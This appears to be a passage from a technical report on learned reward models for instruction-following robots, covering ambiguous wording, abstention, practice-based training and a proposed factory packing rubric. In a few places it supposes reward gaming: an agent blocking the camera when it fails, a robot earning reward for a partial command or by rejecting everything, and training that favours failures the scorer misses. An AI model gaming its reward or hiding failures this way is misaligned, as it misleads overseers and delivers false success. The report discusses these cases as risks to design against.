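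The published results combine all ten wordings, so they don't show how much a model's score for one video depends on the wording. A model that is slightly wrong on every wording could get the same combined result as one that is right on nine and completely wrong on the tenth. The ReWiND and D&A results also don't report how often a new wording makes a model accept a failed attempt. That rate matters most for training a policy, since false positives do the most harm. Both tests used wordings from researchers or a language model. Scoring recorded attempts against the requests that Watts and Cui collected, including those with typing errors, would provide much of the missing evidence.

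### RoboReward's corrected instructions

*RoboReward* removed some of the variation in its instructions before training. A small language model first corrected their spelling and grammar without changing their meaning, fixing errors such as "palce dishes in the dish rack". The benchmark comes from the same cleaned data. The pipeline also discarded ambiguous examples.

Removing misspelled instructions and doubtful labels is sensible because they add noise, which makes it harder to measure how well a model judges the video. But a low error on the resulting benchmark is evidence only about clear, correctly spelled commands. It doesn't show how RoboReward scores an attempt when the instruction contains errors, or when two careful people would disagree about what it means.

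One could run the same correction on each instruction before it reaches the reward model. The corrector would then be part of the reward and would need testing too. It receives only text, which isn't always enough to detect a typo. If a user types "leave the racked one out", every word is spelled correctly. Someone looking at the scene might guess that the user meant "cracked", unless there was also a mug on the drying rack.

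### Letting a model say that it can't tell

RoboReward must score every attempt from 1 to 5. D&A gives 0% if all the required objects are missing, and its prompt has no option for unclear evidence. A model therefore has to produce a number even when the visual evidence doesn't show whether a mug is cracked.

An intermediate score is a poor way to express uncertainty. In RoboReward, a score of 3 means partial completion. If the model also outputs a 3 when it is unclear whether the chipped mug counts as good, nobody can tell a half-finished task from a finished one that may be wrong.

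Benchmarks for other kinds of model do allow for this. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether language models decline to answer questions that have no answer. Saying "I don't know" or pointing out a problem with the question counts as declining, but answering the question as written without expressing any doubt does not. The reasoning models of the time did badly on this test.

*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) applies the idea to agents that answer questions about their surroundings. The researchers showed 50 people first-person videos of indoor spaces and had them ask questions. Of 500 questions, 32.4% were too ambiguous to answer from the available evidence. Because these were questions, the figure may not apply to instructions like the one about the mugs, but it suggests that people often leave out information when they speak freely.

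A reward model that could abstain would also need a rule for how training handles abstentions. Counting them as failures would penalize good work that the camera didn't capture. Leaving them out would avoid that, but the agent could learn to block the camera whenever an attempt went badly if failures reduced its reward. It would be safer to get the missing evidence, as VeriCUA does for computer tasks by inspecting the application.

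### When asking is worth it

Inspecting a mug can reveal a crack, but someone has to ask the speaker to find out whether they would keep a chipped one. Suppose 60% of people would keep it, and the reward is 1 for doing what the speaker wants and 0 otherwise. Putting the mug back then earns 0.6 on average and leaving it out earns 0.4, so a policy trained on this reward always puts it back and is wrong for 40% of people. If asking lowers the reward by 0.1 and always gets a clear answer, asking first earns 0.9. If 95% of people would keep the mug, asking would still earn 0.9, but putting it back would earn 0.95, so the robot should put it back without asking.

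An agent can learn to ask questions only if the reward takes the answers into account. If the reward model receives just the original instruction and the final scene, asking takes time and never raises the score. The agent also needs someone to answer its questions during training, and the people recorded in DeepMind's playroom couldn't do that.

Luketina and colleagues suggested in 2019 that agents could learn to look for the information they need. People can also correct a robot while it works. In their study of negation, Li and colleagues cite LILAC, which accepts spoken or written corrections while a person and a robot share control. A correction, like an answer, affects the reward by changing what counts as success partway through the attempt, so a reward model that still used the original instruction would penalise the robot for obeying the correction.

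### Have pretrained models already closed the gap?

There is a good case that reward models handle unfamiliar instructions better than robot policies do, at least when the wording is what's new. Robot policies may handle new wording badly because retraining damages the language ability of the pretrained models they start from. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) found that some of this ability was lost in training. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) found that models designed to preserve it did better on paraphrases than ordinary models that had been trained on other paraphrases. A reward model doesn't have to output movements, so it can use a pretrained model unchanged.

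The strongest evidence comes from *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The system predicts how a frozen video-language model would represent a video of each possible movement. It then measures how well each prediction matches the instruction and carries out the movement that matches best. The match score works like a reward. The system needed no language labels for training.

The system was tested on 288 simulated tasks in which a robot had to move a cube to a picture. The instructions and pictures were new and required general knowledge of things like animals and landmarks, but the movements were familiar. The system solved 87% of the tasks. Ten retrained policies averaged 90% on their training tasks but only 22% on the new ones, because they moved the wrong cube or chose the wrong destination. The system's performance depended on the size of its language model. Even when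 given the true future videos, a smaller version of the model reached only 33%, compared with 93% for the full-sized one.

D&A's results support the same conclusion. Its scores rose as the underlying models improved, and with GPT-6 Astra it outperformed the three reward models in its comparison that were trained on robot data.

All these tests, however, use instructions with one right answer. Each of the 288 tasks has one correct cube and one correct destination. Paraphrase tests also remove anything ambiguous. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) required a language model to preserve every object, attribute, relation and goal when rewording a command, and used a second model to reject versions that didn't. High scores on such tests show that a model can interpret the sentence, but not that it can identify which mugs a particular speaker considers good.

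A stronger model can still narrow that part of the gap by guessing well, as people often do. It may infer from "cracked" that "good" means undamaged, and use the dust on the shelf to work out where each mug stood. How much such guesses would help depends on how often real requests have more than one reasonable interpretation, but none of these tests of robots and reward models measured that. Researchers could give the same sentence and video to several people who had each wanted the job done, and check whether a reward model can predict where their verdicts differ.

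## What workplace use would require

Robots that take instructions in words already do paid work. Two companies, Weave and Ultra, run robots on general-purpose models from Physical Intelligence. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's pack customers' orders in warehouses. Physical Intelligence (2026) published both companies' accounts. One Ultra robot packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with remote staff taking over when it had trouble. If that figure is a share of working time, as Weave's figures are, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

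Both companies compared models trained to imitate recorded examples, and neither mentions a reward model. Their robots improved through better base models and more data. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's recordings in pretraining, interventions per load of laundry fell by half. For workplace use, a learned reward therefore has to outperform imitation.

Google DeepMind has a pilot project with the carmaker Mercedes-Benz that uses the robot model *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced in November. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, says humanoid robots took metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them. It reports a 96% success rate, but Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or the speed. The report quotes the head of the robots' manufacturer, who credits a few weeks of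 further training. The report doesn't mention a learned reward, so it is not evidence for or against using one.

A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the task during the pilot. It may have judged the robot's progress, since Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* lists verifying success among that version's abilities. But a model can check work as it happens without its scores being used to train the policy.

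### How π∗₀.₆ learns from practice

Physical Intelligence's π∗₀.₆ model comes closer to the methods in this report. In *π∗₀.₆*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) trained it to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The company first described the model in *π∗₀.₆* (Physical Intelligence, 2025), where one example is a robot that assembled and labelled 59 chocolate boxes in a factory.

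After each practice attempt, a person marks it as a success or a failure. Each step before the end carries a penalty of 1 point, success adds no further penalty, and failure adds a large one. A value function learns to predict the remaining total, given the camera images and the instruction. In a successful attempt, this total is minus the number of steps remaining. The value function receives the same instruction text as the policy, so it can give one image different values under different instructions.

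The value function shows which actions helped. The advantage of a stretch of N steps is

A = (rewards during the N steps) + V(afterwards) − V(before),

where V is the predicted value. Suppose the model predicts that a robot needs 400 more steps to fold a shirt. If it predicts 330 after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400, or +20. If the robot crumples the shirt and the prediction becomes 420, the advantage is −70. (The numbers are invented, and the real values are scaled to lie between −1 and 0.)

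During training, the policy receives the words "Advantage: positive" with actions whose advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" with the others. In deployment, it always receives "Advantage: positive". This lets the policy learn from bad attempts without copying them. When a person takes over to correct the robot, the corrections automatically count as positive.

Amin and colleagues compared the final model with a version fine-tuned on demonstrations alone. Practice more than doubled successes per hour on espresso and on the most varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final model's success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

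In one experiment, the robot had to meet a quality standard by folding a T-shirt so that the collar was centred and facing up. It started from a position in which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time.

This is good evidence that a value function can turn people's verdicts into useful guidance for real work, but not that a model can replace those verdicts, because people supplied all of them. Amin and colleagues also trained a separate policy for each task, so the results provide little evidence about whether the value function can distinguish similar instructions.

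Physical Intelligence lists several successors, including a faster reinforcement learning method for precise tasks, from March 2026, and a service that lets customers fine-tune its models, from October. According to the company's *π0.7* (2026), the newer model π₀.₇ follows unfamiliar commands and performs as well as models fine-tuned for a single task. Better general policies should need less practice at each site, but someone still has to judge whether the work meets the site's standard.

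### One instruction on a packing line

Suppose a factory wants a robot to learn "pack the brackets, reject any with burrs" (thin ridges of metal left by cutting or drilling). None of the companies above has described training a robot for such a job with a learned reward, so the steps below are a proposal, and only some are supported by experiments.

The factory would first collect the wording its staff use. One supervisor might say "box these up and bin the sharp ones", and another "anything with a lip goes back". The first would have a sharp-edged bracket scrapped and the second would have it filed smooth, so the factory has to decide which it wants before anyone can score an attempt. The benefit of collecting staff wording is inferred from laboratory tests, which have shown that wording affects robot policies and, to a lesser extent, reward models.

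The policy and the reward model can receive different instructions. In *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning*, Bhatia, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) improved a robot's performance by learning which commands to give its policy. The policy failed at "put the hammer on the plate and pick up the mushroom", partly because it confused the hammer with other objects, but "move down and grasp" worked as a first step. The method needed fewer than 100 attempts on a real robot. A workplace that uses this method should keep giving the reward model the supervisor's instruction, because otherwise the robot could earn full reward for moving down and grasping.

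Next, the site would turn its acceptance criteria into a rubric. The limit here is invented.

| Criterion | Evidence | If the robot misses it |
|---|---|---|
| No packed bracket has a burr higher than 0.1 mm | A close-up image or gauge reading of each bracket | The attempt fails |
| Every bracket within the limit is in the carton | A count of the brackets in the carton and the reject bin | The score falls |
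| Every rejected bracket is in the reject bin | An image of the bench and the bin | The score falls |
| The gripper has not bent or scratched a bracket | Images from before and after | The attempt fails |

Packing a burr fails the whole attempt, just as a forbidden behaviour does in some rubrics for software agents. Without the second criterion, a robot could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

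Amin and colleagues' annotators used written criteria of this kind, such as the quality of a fold or the stability of a stack of boxes, and combined them into one yes-or-no verdict. This supports using rubrics to guide human graders, but the site would have to test whether a reward model can apply this rubric to video as reliably as an inspector.

The site also needs recordings of failures. It could run the starting policy and keep every attempt, making sure to include burred brackets in the carton, good brackets in the bin, and burrs that face away from the camera. If 1% of brackets have burrs, the robot would have to handle 30,000 to encounter 300 burred ones, so staff should set burred brackets aside and feed them in. Burrs made with a file may look different from those left by a worn tool, so it is safer to use real ones.

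### Fine-tuning on failures

The best evidence on how to use these recordings comes from RoboFAC, a dataset of about 11,000 successes, failures and corrections from 16 tasks in 53 scenes, some of them simulated. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned both Robometer and Qwen3-VL-4B, the general model they had built Robometer from, on this dataset. They either trained all the weights or used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

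| Model | Ranking of attempts | Average gap between final rewards for success and failure | Correlation of progress with time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, all weights | 0.102 | 0.008 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3-VL, LoRA | 0.067 | 0.005 | 0.701 |
| Robometer, not fine-tuned | 0.436 | 0.141 | 0.652 |
| Robometer, all weights | 0.802 | 0.302 | 0.884 |
| Robometer, LoRA | 0.786 | 0.271 | 0.875 |

If there are no ties, a ranking score of 0.80 means that 90% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.10 means that 55% are. The general model learned that scores should rise over time but barely learned to score failures lower, even though its training data contained failures. A site should therefore start from an existing reward model. LoRA did almost as well as full fine-tuning and needs only one GPU, so computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

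A lack of data may limit workplace use. Few sites could record 11,000 attempts at one job, and it isn't clear how many they would need. In Thiruvenkadam and colleagues' experiments, a few failed attempts per task were enough to improve Robometer, though adding more didn't always help. RoboFAC also contains mistakes in handling objects, which are much easier to see than a burr.

The site would also need a passing score to decide which cartons to accept, because a good ranking doesn't provide one. It would have to choose that score using inspectors' labels, then test it on brackets not used in fine-tuning. Two inspectors should label each attempt separately, because their disagreements would show where the rubric is unclear. They should also label before seeing the model's score. The evidence for this comes from software agents, where annotators changed many of their verdicts after reading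 a judge's reasons.

### What it costs to show that false positives are rare

A reward model that correctly rejects all 300 failed attempts in a test could still have a false positive rate above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of no mistakes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 4.9% when p is 1% and n is 300. A model with a rate of 1% or more would therefore pass the test less than 5% of the time, so the site can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

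| Failed attempts, with no false positives | Upper bound with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single mistake raises the number of failures needed for the 1% bound from 300 to about 475. The bound also applies only to the mix of failures tested. If 60 of the 300 were cartons containing a burred bracket, and the rest were dropped brackets and other obvious errors, the bound for burrs would be 4.9%. Filming 30 burred brackets ten times each wouldn't solve this, because recordings of the same bracket are not independent.

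Collecting the failures takes the most time. If the robot fails once in ten attempts, 300 failures take 3,000 attempts. At two minutes each, that is 100 hours of robot time. Each inspector has to label all 3,000 attempts to find the failures, which takes 50 hours at a minute per attempt.

A weaker policy that failed half the time would produce 300 failures in 600 attempts. But training changes which failures occur, favouring those the reward model accepts, as the wrong-drawer experiments showed. A test run before training therefore doesn't cover the trained policy, and the site has to repeat it afterwards, when failures are rarest and take longest to collect.

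Whether a 1% false positive rate is good enough depends on what the model is used for. Suppose the site also uses it to decide which cartons can leave, and the robot packs 100,000 cartons a year and gets 2% of them wrong. With a 1% false positive rate, the model would release 20 of the 2,000 bad cartons. A test would need 3,000 failures to show that the model would release no more than two.

### When the parts or the wording change

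A change in the instruction's wording is the easiest kind to check. The site can rescore its existing recordings under the new instruction, without running the robot, and see whether any verdicts change that shouldn't. If the new wording changes the standard, for instance by allowing burrs up to 0.2 mm, inspectors also have to relabel the recordings.

A new bracket, supplier, coating or camera position requires new recordings, because the old ones don't show what has changed. Some evidence suggests that accuracy doesn't carry over to new conditions. Without fine-tuning, Robometer had a ranking score of 0.64 on Liang and colleagues' own videos from new scenes, but 0.44 on RoboFAC. Amin and colleagues tested each policy only in the setting where it had practised, so their results don't show how well it would work with a different box or coffee machine. Deciding how large a change should trigger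 a new test requires judgement.

### Burrs that the camera can't see

If a camera image is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 60 centimetres of bench, each pixel spans about half a millimetre. A burr 0.1 millimetres high is about a fifth of a pixel, and no amount of fine-tuning would let a model detect it reliably. In the image from a second camera that covered only 5 centimetres, the burr would span two or three pixels, provided the light caught the edge.

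Some faults don't show up in any image. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer has no direct information about contact forces or how securely the gripper is holding an object, so it may miss a failure until the effects become visible. For the brackets, it would make sense to measure the burrs with a gauge or a dedicated inspection camera and use the reward model to judge the packing. The policy also needs the measurements, because a robot that can't tell which brackets have burrs can't learn to sort them, however accurate its reward is.

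### Scores that arrive too late

A score used only to train the policy can arrive hours after the attempt. Amin and colleagues use the value function only during training, so it adds no delay to the policy, which takes 100 to 150 milliseconds to choose its next actions.

Stopping the robot before it drops a burred bracket into the carton is much harder. Google tested how well Gemini Robotics ER 2 can find a particular moment in a task, such as when to stop pouring coffee. The model was accurate 91.3% of the time, and its average timing error was 0.96 seconds. A gripper moving at half a metre per second travels 48 centimetres in that time, so the bracket could already be in the carton.

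Giving the model more video doesn't necessarily help. Zhang and colleagues point out that a longer record is better evidence of what has happened but makes a model harder to use during the task. The robot could instead hold each bracket above the carton until the model's result arrives. With 20 brackets per carton and a one-second wait for each, that would add 20 seconds per carton.

### Resets and costly mistakes

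Even when a reward model does the scoring, someone has to put things back after each practice attempt, as in Liang and colleagues' dish-rack experiment. Amin and colleagues also relied on people for resets. Each round of box assembly had 960 attempts, which would take 16 hours to reset at one minute each.

A packing line has an advantage here because new brackets keep arriving. But staff would still have to unpack every bad carton, and any bracket the gripper bent would be unusable.

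Amin and colleagues relied on randomness in the policy's actions, along with human corrections, to discover better ways of doing a task. That is acceptable when the worst result is a badly folded shirt, but not when a single mistake could injure someone or let a burr cut through a car's wiring. Their reward also gives every failure the same penalty, so a robot can't learn from it that one kind of failure is a hundred times worse than another.

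A site can avoid some of these risks by training on recordings. Liang and colleagues trained policies on a mix of good and poor demonstrations of two tasks, without any new attempts by the robot, an arm that was absent from Robometer's training data. With Robometer's rewards, the success rate was on average 2.4 times that of the best alternative. However, a policy trained this way can't learn from mistakes missing from its recordings, and the recordings are unlikely to include the most serious ones.

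Liang and colleagues suggest giving Robometer a separate output that detects dangerous states, which it isn't trained to recognise. Until someone tests that, a site would need protections that work even when the reward model is wrong, such as a force limit on the gripper and an inspector who checks cartons before they leave. The need for such protections is an inference, since none of these experiments involved dangerous mistakes.
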